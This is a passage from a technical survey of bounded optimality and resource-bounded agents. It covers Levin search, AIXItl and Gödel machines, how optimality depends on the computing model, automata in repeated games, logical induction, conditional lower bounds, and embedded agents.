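where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. For a 20-bit program that takes one second, this is about 12 days. For a 100-bit program, it is about 4 × 10²² years.

The factor doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored. So if a classically optimal program p exists, and checking an answer takes no longer than finding one, Levin search is also classically optimal, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. It is then also ABO, with a k that may be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Russell and Subramanian write that they would be happy with an ABO program "unless k were enormous", but their definition allows an enormous k.

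Levin search works poorly when checking answers is slow. Checking a product of two large matrices, for example, may take about as much work as calculating it, and Levin search has to check a vast number of wrong answers. It is even less suitable for choosing a program to control an agent throughout its life. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that the agent could test only one such program, because the test would last its whole life.

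Hutter's nearly fastest algorithm, described earlier, replaces these checks with proofs. The factor of 5 in its running time has a similar origin to the factor of four above. The algorithm runs the best program found so far for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, starting again each time. In the worst case this takes four times as many steps as the program's time limit, and since it gets only 80% of the processor's time, the factor becomes 4/0.8, or 5. For a program p with time limit t, the constant d, which multiplies the time needed to calculate that limit, and the additive constant c are

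$$d=40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t)},\qquad c=40\cdot2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\text{proof})^2\big)$$

The constant c is so large because the algorithm checks all proofs in order of length, and the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. The algorithm could save its results to avoid repeating this work when it solves the same problem for new inputs.

The constant d matters little if the time limit is a simple formula such as n³, which takes almost no time to calculate. But for some programs, the only way to calculate a limit is to run the program and count its steps. Hutter's algorithm may then take 5 + d times as long as the program itself. If the program and its time limit total 100 bits, d is about 5 × 10³¹.

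The algorithm competes only with programs that can be proved correct in the formal system it searches for proofs. It is not one of those programs itself, an observation Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. A proof in that system that the algorithm is correct would also establish that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

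### AIXItl

AIXItl applies the same idea to agents. Hutter first considered a version of AIXI whose prior includes only environments with programs of at most l bits that run in time t. But this version takes about 2ˡ times as long as a planner that knows its environment and searches every possible future. In chess, this guarantees good results only against programs that examine every line of play, which play weakly when their time is limited.

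He therefore limits the agent programs instead. In each round, a program must produce both an action and a number w, its "claim" about how much reward it will earn from then on. A program is valid if its claims are never higher than the true value of following it under AIXI's prior. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of $\ell_P$ bits and find those that prove that some program is valid.
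2. Keep the programs that have at most l bits.
3. In each round, run every remaining program for at most t steps. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

The first two steps happen once, before the agent acts, and take a time of order $\ell_P^2\cdot2^{\ell_P}$. Each decision then takes a time of order

$$t\cdot2^{l}$$

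Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program that meets the limits on length and time and has a short enough proof of validity. "Effectively" means that AIXItl's claimed reward is always at least as high as the other program's. The theorem doesn't compare the rewards the two would actually earn.

Suppose program A would earn 0.9 but can justify a claim of only 0.3, while program B would earn 0.5 and can justify a claim of 0.5. AIXItl follows B because B's justified claim is higher. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl beats only programs that can justify their outputs, though he doubts that a complex program could find good actions without some process of justification.

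Switching programs can also cause losses. Each claim assumes that the same program will choose all later actions. Suppose program A claims 0.8 in the first round and starts a plan worth that much, but fails to justify any claim in the second. If program B's claim of 0.1 is then the highest, AIXItl switches to B and may abandon a plan that was going well. Hutter notes that a program may have difficulty continuing another's strategy, as a chess player may when taking over someone else's game.

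Randomness is another way to do better than AIXItl. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) describes two AIXItl agents that play rock-paper-scissors many times, and the one with more computing power always wins. But if a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a very simple player that chooses at random would average 0.5 against either of them, while a deterministic player whose moves are fully predictable can score 0. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, which compares only deterministic programs.

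*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) avoids the limit on program length by using programming languages in which every program halts. The agent's prior can then include infinitely many environments, and a computer can still calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. If two actions had exactly the same value, the computer might never finish comparing them, so Katayama adds random digits to the prior probabilities, which makes exact ties occur with probability zero.

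"More powerful" in the title refers to this wider range of environments. No such language can express every computable environment, and the agent has no fixed time limit for its decisions, so the result is not a better program for a given machine.

AIXItl needs a huge amount of computation even when its limits on program and proof length are small. If programs can be up to 100 bits long and proofs up to 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, the setup takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, and each decision may then take up to about 10³⁰ times t.

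### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could in principle reduce such costs because it can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with some program for dealing with its environment, which could be AIXItl or something much simpler. Alongside that program, it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would be worth making at once:

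$$u(\text{switch now})>u(\text{keep running the current program})$$

The utility u covers the rest of the machine's lifetime and accounts for the resources that computation uses. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the initial software and the utility function. The hardware axioms specify, for example, how the memory's contents change from one step to the next.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided its axioms are consistent. That is, switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The proof works because the current program includes the searcher, so the utility of keeping that program already reflects all the rewrites the searcher might find later.

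Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit per hour. Switching to new code would earn 2 units per hour, or 200 units in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would find code worth 3 units per hour after ten hours, keeping the current program is worth 10 + 270, or 280 units, so the machine can't prove from true axioms that switching is better. If the new code kept the searcher and found the same improvement after ten hours, switching would be worth 290 units, and the machine should switch as soon as it has the proof.

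This theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it compares a rewrite only with what the present machine would otherwise do. It doesn't show that the rewritten program is the best one the hardware could run, or guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. A machine that starts with a poor program and never finds a proof that a rewrite would be better will keep that program forever.

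Assuming that the axioms are consistent also doesn't guarantee real improvements, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the axioms describe every memory access as taking one step, but accesses to very large tables take 200. The machine might prove that it would save time by replacing a calculation with a large table, make the change, and become slower. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic version should prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. But those probabilities would also have to come from axioms about the hardware.

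The initial proof search is a form of Levin search, so it can take about 2ˡ times as long as the best proof-finding program of l bits. Schmidhuber replies that such constants reduce the machine's utility, which gives it a reason to remove them. He imagines a machine that begins with AIXItl in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof could show that the machine should skip AIXItl's setup and start pressing the lever. This works because the axioms already state that pressing it always brings a reward.

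Potapov and colleagues object that an agent learns about its environment from experience and can therefore prove in only very few cases that a change will help. Schmidhuber answers a similar objection by pointing out that axioms of probability allow proofs about expected rewards. That is true, but someone still has to supply axioms strong enough to connect past experience with future reward.

Some newer systems drop the requirement of proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls it "impractical" and describes coding agents that modify their own code and then take coding tests. The system keeps an archive of every agent it discovers and can return to any of them, so a change that doesn't help at first may still lead to a better agent later. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if there is enough statistical evidence that it improves a specified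 measure of performance, and they allocate the risk of error across the series of changes. Their guarantee is weaker than a proof because some accepted changes may be harmful. A stricter test would accept fewer harmful changes but would also reject more of the useful ones.

### Paying for the search

Since 120 divided by log₁₀ 2 is about 398.6, 2ˡ exceeds Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations once l reaches 399 bits. The table shows where the computation each construction requires exceeds 10¹²⁰ operations, with all unspecified constants set to one.

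| Construction | Rivals it covers | Cost exceeds 10¹²⁰ at |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | All programs for a problem with checkable answers | Program of 399 bits |
| Nearly fastest algorithm | Programs with provable correctness and time limits | Proof of 376 bits |
| AIXItl, one decision | Programs of limited length and time with provable claims | Program of 399 bits |
| AIXItl, setup | The same programs | Proof of 382 bits |
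| Gödel machine, initial search | Its own current program and later rewrites | Proof-finding program of 399 bits |

Most of these figures are upper limits, and a search may succeed much sooner. Hutter mentions that researchers have used Levin search to solve rather difficult machine-learning problems despite its large constant. But AIXItl's setup can't finish early, because it always goes through every string of the chosen length.

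Experience can shorten the search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on Ray Solomonoff's observation that an agent can describe a new solution more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. They prove that, for tasks with checkable answers, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information shared by the past data and the solution. Each shared bit therefore halves the search. If earlier problems supply 80 bits of a 100-bit solution, the factor in Levin's bound falls from about 10³⁰ to about a million.

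AIXItl has a very short program, whose length grows only with the logarithm of its limits on computation time and program length, but it needs an enormous amount of computation. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that getting the same result with less computation can require a much longer program. For example, a neural network trained on a chess engine's evaluations can play strongly without searching, but it contains the results of a great deal of earlier computation.

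Sunehag therefore counts the work needed to acquire an ability separately from the work needed to use it. Suppose a table takes a million steps to build and saves 100 steps each time the agent uses it. The table saves work overall only after 10,000 uses, so whether the best program for a machine builds the table depends on how long the machine will run.

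## Do bounded results survive a change of computing model?

Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard of rationality", meaning that the best program can change when the machine does. They expected asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) to be more robust because it lets a program make up for a disadvantage by running on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. This works for some changes of machine, but no constant factor is enough when the disadvantage grows with the size of the problem.

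### Speeding up one rule

In the earlier three-rule example, the deadline falls at random within 10 seconds. The quick, medium and slow rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose a new processor's parallel hardware cuts the slow rule's running time to 3.5 seconds but doesn't speed up the other two. The slow rule now finishes before the deadline with probability 0.65, so running it alone is worth 0.7 × 0.65, or 0.455.

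| Program | Original machine | Slow rule takes 3.5 s | All rules ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.651 |
| Quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.385 | 0.651 |

"Quick, medium" was a bounded-optimal program on the original machine but is only asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO) on the new one. On a machine k times as fast as the new one, its value is 0.5 − 0.25/k, which reaches 0.455 when k is about 5.6.

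The old program is only narrowly ABO on the new processor. It never runs the slow rule, so more speed can't raise its value above 0.5. If the new processor ran the slow rule in less than 2.86 seconds, that rule alone would be worth more than 0.5, and the old program wouldn't be ABO. The last column shows that even when every rule speeds up equally, the best program on one machine can fail to be ABO on a faster copy of it.

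Russell and Subramanian's universal program, which runs programs for longer and longer deadlines, doesn't have this weakness. Making every rule ten times as fast has the same effect as moving the deadline ten times further away, and the universal program works for any deadline. It also works when the speed-up is uneven, provided no rule gets slower and none gets more than c times faster. Any other program would finish at least as much by a given moment on the original machine sped up c times as it does on the new machine. The universal program needs a further factor of four to match that, so a speed-up of 4c is always enough. For the parallel processor, c is 2, which makes the speed-up eightfold.

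### Gaps that grow with the problem

A palindrome is a string that reads the same backwards, such as "level". A Turing machine with two tapes can recognise one by copying the string to the second tape, returning one head to the start, and comparing the two copies in opposite directions. This takes about 3n steps for a string of n symbols. A machine with one tape can shuttle between the two ends, checking one pair of symbols at a time, which takes about n²/2 steps.

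F. C. Hennie proved in 1965 that no one-tape program avoids this quadratic growth. The head can carry information along the tape only in its internal state, so a machine with 16 states carries at most 4 bits per trip. If a long run of zeros separates the two halves of the string, the machine needs many long trips across the zeros.

For a string of a million symbols, the two-tape method takes about 3 million steps and the shuttling method takes about 500 billion, or about 170,000 times as many. For a billion symbols, it takes about 170 million times as many. If an agent earns more the sooner it recognises a palindrome, the shuttling program is ABO on the one-tape machine. It stops being ABO if the machine gains a second tape, because no single speedup factor k is large enough for strings of every length.

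Quantum computers create a similar gap. To find one marked item in an unsorted list of N items, an ordinary computer has to check N/2 of them on average. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about 0.79√N steps. Each step checks a superposition of all the items and slightly raises the chance of measuring the marked one. For N = 10¹², an ordinary computer needs 500 billion checks on average, and Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000.

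Changing the computing model can change what the best agent does as well as how fast it acts. Suppose an agent has time for a million checks and can either search for an item worth 1, hidden among a trillion possibilities, or take a safe reward of 0.5. With an ordinary computer, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the item, so it should take the safe reward. With a quantum computer that works at the same speed, it would almost certainly find the item, so it should search.

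A quantum step may be much slower than an ordinary one. If a quantum step takes a millisecond and an ordinary check takes a nanosecond, searching 10¹² items takes about 8 minutes on average with the ordinary search and 13 minutes with the quantum search. For 10¹⁶ items, the ordinary search takes about 58 days and the quantum search about 22 hours. Bounded optimality for a fixed task depends on these step times, whereas asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) depends only on how the total times grow with the size of the problem.

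Even for ordinary computers, the standard model for analysing algorithms, the random-access machine, is unrealistic because it treats every memory access as one step. Bits take up space and signals can't travel faster than light, so if bits are packed at a fixed density in three dimensions, the time to reach the furthest one grows at least as fast as the cube root of their number. If each bit fills a cube one micrometre wide, 10¹² bits fill a cube one centimetre wide, which light crosses in 33 picoseconds. A memory of 10²⁴ bits is 100 metres wide, and light takes 10,000 times as long to cross it.

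Consider two programs that must work through a chain of n results, where each result determines the next question. One looks up every result in a table with n entries. The other recalculates each result with 40 operations in a small, fast memory. If every access takes one step, both programs need time proportional to n, and either could be ABO. If a table lookup takes n^(1/3) steps, the table program needs n^(4/3) steps, while the other still needs 40n. The table program is slower once n exceeds 64,000, and the gap grows without limit.

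The same fact complicates a version of ABO that gives a program k times as much memory instead of k times the speed. A memory 1,000 times as large is about ten times as wide, so the larger physical machine would also be slower.

### The invariance thesis

Computer scientists' standard reason for not worrying much about these differences is the invariance thesis, which Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas proposed in 1984. Under this thesis, all reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. For example, a one-tape machine can simulate t steps of a two-tape machine in roughly t² steps. The palindrome gap is therefore the largest this change of machine can produce, and both machines can solve the same problems in polynomial time.

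The word "reasonable" excludes some machines that people have seriously studied. Suppose a machine can multiply whole numbers of any length in one step. If it starts with 2 and squares repeatedly, after 400 steps it has a number with about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ binary digits, which is more than the number of operations Lloyd estimates the observable universe has performed. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 that a machine with such powers could factor a number in a number of steps proportional to its length. We can exclude this machine on physical grounds, because long numbers take time to read and write. If we excluded it only because Turing machines can't simulate it efficiently, the thesis would be true by definition.

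The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can simulate any physically realisable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. This is stronger than the physical Church-Turing thesis discussed earlier, which puts no limit on how slow the simulation may be.

Grover's algorithm is consistent with the extended thesis because its advantage is only quadratic, but Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm challenges the thesis. It lets a quantum computer factor an n-bit number in roughly n³ steps, or about 10¹⁰ for a 2,048-bit number. The number field sieve, the standard method for ordinary computers, would need about 5 × 10³³ operations by a common estimate, and its running time grows faster than any polynomial. The extended thesis is false if engineers can build reliable quantum computers of any size and ordinary computers have no fast way to factor,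 though nobody has proved the second condition.

### How machine-independent is ABO?

Russell and Subramanian write that ABO will provide "the same degree of theoretical robustness and machine-independence" for bounded agents as asymptotic complexity does for ordinary programs. They are right about problems where the reward depends only on how soon the program gives a correct answer, because ABO is then the same as classical optimality. But classical optimality isn't completely machine-independent either, since the best possible exponent for recognising palindromes is 2 on one machine and 1 on another.

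For other tasks, ABO is less robust than the comparison suggests. In the last column of the table, a bounded-optimal program is no longer even ABO after a uniform speed-up, which never happens to a classically optimal algorithm. Russell and Subramanian partly anticipate this, speculating that ABO designs should be stable over a wide range of machines as long as the computer isn't so small that minor changes in speed alter the best design. A machine with three rules is clearly that small, but they give no general test for when a computer is big enough.

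We could instead define a weaker kind of ABO that allows a polynomial slowdown. On classical problems it would give the same result on every reasonable machine, but it would also allow very bad programs. If the best program takes a million steps and finishes in one second, a program that takes a million squared steps needs more than 11 days.

### Cooperation between finite automata

Game theorists have their own results about bounded agents. Many of these results use a much simpler machine, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory.

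In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Now suppose they play N rounds and both know N. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because a defector can't be punished afterward. So they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect in every round.

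Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limited memory can change this. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, cooperation becomes an equilibrium in a game of N rounds if both players are automata with at least two states but fewer than N. In a ten-round game against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, the only profitable deviation is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round. An automaton needs ten states to do this. Its input is the same after every round because the opponent keeps cooperating, so if it returned to an earlier state while cooperating, it would go on cooperating forever.

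Cooperation is still possible with more states than this, but it requires more elaborate strategies. *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives a rough form of Neyman's result, which says that if the number of states lies between n^(1/k) and n^k in a game of n rounds, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of more than 3 − 1/k. For k = 2 and 100 rounds, that means 10 to 10,000 states and an average payoff above 2.5. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that once both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

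*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the way such cooperation usually comes about. The equilibrium makes the players follow a pattern so complicated that it "exhausts" the machine, leaving no states for counting rounds. The result is therefore very sensitive to the memory limit.

It also depends on how we measure memory. An automaton needs a million states to count a million rounds, but an ordinary computer can do it with a 20-bit counter. For a million rounds, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's threshold is a number of states that is about 300,000 digits long, but 125 kilobytes of memory has that many possible states. This doesn't prove that a computer with 125 kilobytes would always defect, because a short program can't produce every possible automaton of that size.

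Cooperative equilibria can survive a move to a more powerful kind of machine. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) note in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* that Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson obtained cooperation between Turing machines with a limited number of states. How long a game must be before these equilibria appear depends on which resource is limited and by how much.

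### Paying for states

Muhammad and Joseph study endless games in which players can use automata of any finite size. Each player's score is their average reward per round minus λ for each state in their automaton. With this scoring, the familiar strategy of cooperating until the other player defects isn't an equilibrium for any positive λ. The strategy needs a second state for punishment, which is never used if both players cooperate, so either player can gain λ by switching to a one-state automaton that always cooperates.

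Their solution is to start both players in the punishment state. Both defect once, as a kind of password, and then cooperate for as long as the other does. If one later defects, the other returns to the opening state and defects too. With the payoffs above, each player scores 3 − 2λ. A one-state player that always defects would get −3 and 5 in alternate rounds, for a score of 1 − λ. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium up to λ = 2, and Muhammad and Joseph's formula implies that a longer password would not sustain it at a higher λ.

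However, other features of the game with no penalty on states disappear as soon as λ is positive. With no penalty, infinitely many different average payoffs are possible in equilibrium. At λ = 0.1, no equilibrium automaton can have more than 81 states, because a bigger one would do worse than always defecting. Only finitely many automata are that small, so only finitely many payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

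The result also depends on when players choose their automata. If they can replace them during the game, mutual cooperation isn't stable under any positive penalty on states, because both players would discard the opening state once they no longer needed it. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram also counted the transitions between states as part of an automaton's complexity, the players defected in every round. The game and the kind of machine are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which features of the automaton are penalized.

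### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) generalises this approach by letting each player choose a Turing machine and making the player's utility depend on the machine's "complexity". Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or anything else that a number can represent. Halpern and Pass write that the choice of computing formalism "is not significant" for their purposes. That is true of their definitions, which work for any machine, but their examples show that the results depend heavily on the details.

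In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. If randomising carries a larger utility penalty than playing a fixed move, no equilibrium exists. Against any strategy, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and has a smaller penalty, so neither player randomises. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching.

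Halpern and Pass show that equilibrium can fail even if the first 10,000 steps are free. After T tosses of a fair coin, every event has a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, which never equals one third, so a player can't choose each of three moves with exactly equal probability within any fixed time. But this depends on the machine having a coin. With a three-sided die, players could randomise exactly in one free step, and the equilibrium would return.

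The effect on near-optimal play is negligible. A player can toss the coin twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and try again after the fourth. The chance that 10,000 tosses aren't enough is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so playing rock in that case barely changes the player's expected payoff. Halpern and Pass also prove that exact equilibria exist if randomising carries no penalty, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines and random mixtures of them.

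Halpern and Pass's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the machine in a less obvious way. In "tit for tat", a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They prove that tit for tat is an equilibrium in a long enough game if using memory reduces a player's payoff and future rewards count for less. With 50 rounds and a 10% discount, defecting in the last round gains about 0.01. A player has to count rounds to do that, so deducting slightly more than 0.01 for the extra memory is enough to prevent it.

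Tit for tat incurs no complexity penalty in their model because the machine receives the opponent's last move as an input and needs no memory to copy it. In Muhammad and Joseph's automata, each state has a fixed action, so tit for tat needs two states. A player facing it could get the same rewards by always cooperating, which needs only one. If each state is penalized, tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium, although the strategy and the game haven't changed.

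The computing model can also change what a single agent should do. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent that has to determine whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and taking more than 2²⁰ steps carries a penalty of 10. Suppose the agent's only method is to try dividing by 2 and by every odd number up to 2²⁰, which takes about 524,000 divisions. If a division takes one step, the agent finishes in time and earns 10. If it takes 40 steps, the agent runs far over the limit and earns 0, so it should pass.

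A better algorithm removes the difference. Modern primality tests need only a few hundred multiplications and divisions for numbers of this size, which fits within the limit on either machine. Changing the machine can therefore reverse the ranking of two programs without affecting the best achievable score.

Some results survive because their upper limit does not depend on computation. Halpern and colleagues also consider an environment that occasionally switches between a good and a bad state. A risky action pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and a safe action always pays 0. The agent gets imperfect signals about the state only when it takes the risky action. Even an agent that always knew the state could average at most 0.5, because the state is good half the time.

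They describe a family of simple automata that approach this limit as the number of states grows, provided the environment switches rarely enough. In one simulation, five states were enough to average more than 0.4. Any machine that can store a small counter and toss a coin can imitate these automata, and no machine can beat the limit. The existence proof and what it establishes therefore still hold on a different machine, if that machine is fast enough to act in every round.

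Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove an even closer match between models. As noted earlier, a decision maker who eventually stops on every endless sequence has one deadline for all of them. With three possible items and a deadline of ten, only 59,049 different beginnings matter, and a finite automaton can store the decision for each. So if a Turing machine can compute such a rule, some finite automaton can too. The match fails for finite lists with no limit on their length, because a Turing machine can check whether such a list is a palindrome and no finite automaton can.

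### Logical induction

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to consequences that an agent hasn't yet worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for doing this that explicitly refers to computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and an agent that gives the statement a probability of 0.5 will buy or sell shares for 50 cents. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any program that gradually proves more statements.

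The existence proof doesn't depend on polynomial time. *Logical Induction* (2016) outlines it in three steps:

1. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader makes no trades.
2. A program can list all the traders and combine them into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day.
3. The agent sets prices at which the supertrader can't profit, so no trader on the list can exploit it.

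The proof requires only that a program can list the traders, so it would also work for traders that run in exponential time. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". The proof wouldn't work for all computable traders, because no program can list exactly those programs that always finish.

The theorem's guarantees about prices depend partly on the class of traders, but some require only very simple traders. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one forever. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore converge, and this holds for almost any class of traders.

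Other properties depend on which patterns the traders can find. Let the nth statement be that the number formed by the first n digits of π has an even number of prime factors. If no polynomial-time trader can predict the answers better than chance, a logical inductor may price each of these statements at about 0.5 on day n. A quantum trader could use Shor's algorithm to factor the number in polynomial time, so an agent that had to resist quantum traders would need to learn the right answers. Ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones, though slowly, so such an agent would still be computable.

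Replacing a one-tape machine with a two-tape machine doesn't change the guarantee, because both have the same polynomial-time traders. If the definition had limited traders to n² steps, a second tape would have changed which traders qualify. Using polynomial time therefore makes the guarantee the same on all ordinary machines, but it doesn't make the agent efficient. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm doesn't address how to choose what to think about with minimal use of resources.

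### Optimality that rests on conjectures

To prove that a program is ABO, we need to know that no rival is much faster. Computer scientists can rarely prove this for realistic machines, so they often assume that certain problems are hard.

Christian Borgs and colleagues found that, in repeated games with three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium appears to be intractable. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) changes the model so that the players are themselves polynomial-time Turing machines with memory. If secure public-key encryption exists, an approximate equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time. In this equilibrium, the players repeat an agreed sequence of moves. If one deviates, the others use their moves to exchange an encrypted secret, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator can't predict.

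Approximate equilibria exist in both models, but whether a fast program can find them depends on the model. If the players had quantum computers, they would need an encryption scheme other than RSA, because Shor's algorithm breaks RSA. If no secure scheme existed, the theorem would still be true, but no case would satisfy its assumptions.

Assumptions about hardness can also turn out to be false. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and for decades researchers improved on it only slightly. The textbook algorithm for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in an n-point network takes about n³ steps. Many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these two assumptions to argue that algorithms for many other problems were close to optimal.

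*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered. The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An agent that uses the textbook method for 3SUM is therefore not ABO, at least if its reward depends only on how quickly it gives a correct answer.

Some related problems reduce to 3SUM or shortest paths, and they now have faster algorithms too. 3SUM or shortest paths reduces to others, so the old argument for their difficulty no longer holds, but no faster algorithm has appeared. One example is finding three points on a line among n points in the plane. Certain algorithms for updating the inverse of a changing matrix also had conditional proofs of optimality when queries must be very fast. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that these algorithms "no longer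 have a believable conditional lower bound". The algorithms may still be optimal. The separate assumption that certain logic puzzles require close to 2ⁿ steps is unaffected.

Unconditional proofs also showed that 3SUM needs about n² steps, and these remain correct because they concern restricted machines. One such machine can test only whether a weighted sum of three input numbers is positive, negative or zero. If each test can involve six numbers, about n log² n tests are enough. For a million numbers, this reduces the count from around 10¹² to around 4 × 10⁸, ignoring constant factors and the work of choosing the tests. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm also does more than the restricted machines can, by converting the problem into one about multiplying matrices.

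Even so, the loss of asymptotic optimality may never matter to a physical agent. The new 3SUM algorithm improves on n² by a factor of n^0.0008. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants hidden in their running times as "enormous". Even ignoring those constants, the input would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new algorithm was twice as fast. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits.

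## What changes when the universe computes the agent?

The machines in the last section differed in speed, memory and instructions, but no agent could damage its own Turing machine, and no opponent could read the tape. Bounded optimality also assumes that the machine is protected from its environment, because M executes a fixed number of instructions per time step whatever happens outside it.

A physical computer affects its environment and is affected by it. A laptop slows down in a hot room and stops when its battery runs out, and radiation occasionally flips a bit in its memory. Its calculations also use power and heat the room. A fixed budget of time and memory is therefore an idealisation, even when the figures are realistic, because the computing takes place in the agent's environment.

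An embedded agent is part of its environment, which computes it and can change it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as everything around her. They contrast her with Alexei, who acts on his world from outside, like someone playing a video game. AIXI, AIXItl and bounded-optimal programs are all in Alexei's position.

### Moving the agent into its environment

In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moved the agent into its environment in three stages.

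The starting point is a resource-bounded agent that can rewrite itself. In each round, its current program takes the latest observation and outputs an action and the program that will run in the next round. The program has a fixed number of steps to do this, and a fixed number of bits for both its code and its working memory. If it doesn't finish in time, default values replace its outputs. The best agent is the one whose initial program has the highest expected utility over a universal mixture of environments. That program is itself computable, although nobody can compute which program it is.

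The second stage is the space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it has in the next round. This may be the proposed program, or a version that an engineer has updated or a fault has damaged. Actions and observations no longer need separate channels, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory. But an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code and delivers the result instantly.

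In the third stage, the environment runs the code too. The value of a space-time-embedded agent is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

and the best agent is the initial program

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,|\pi_1|\le\tilde l}V(\pi_1)$$

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at time t, ρ gives the probability of each possible next content, u is the designer's utility function, and γ is the discount weight. AIXI's decision rule has a maximum for every round, but this one has a single maximum, over the initial program, followed only by sums, because ρ computes everything the agent does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the people who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and add that these people are also part of the environment.

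| Agent | Location of its code and memory | What runs the code | Limits in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-bounded | A separate machine | The separate machine | Time per round, memory |
| Space-embedded | The environment | A separate machine with unlimited power | None |
| Space-time-embedded | The environment | The environment | Length of the initial program |

The last model needs no time limit because ρ determines how much computing the agent gets. It needs no lasting memory limit either, since the agent may spread into neighbouring memory or lose some of its own. Only the initial program's length needs a limit, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. The limit also guarantees that a best program exists, since there are only finitely many to compare.

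One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each "live" or "dead". A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 for each step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 after that. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

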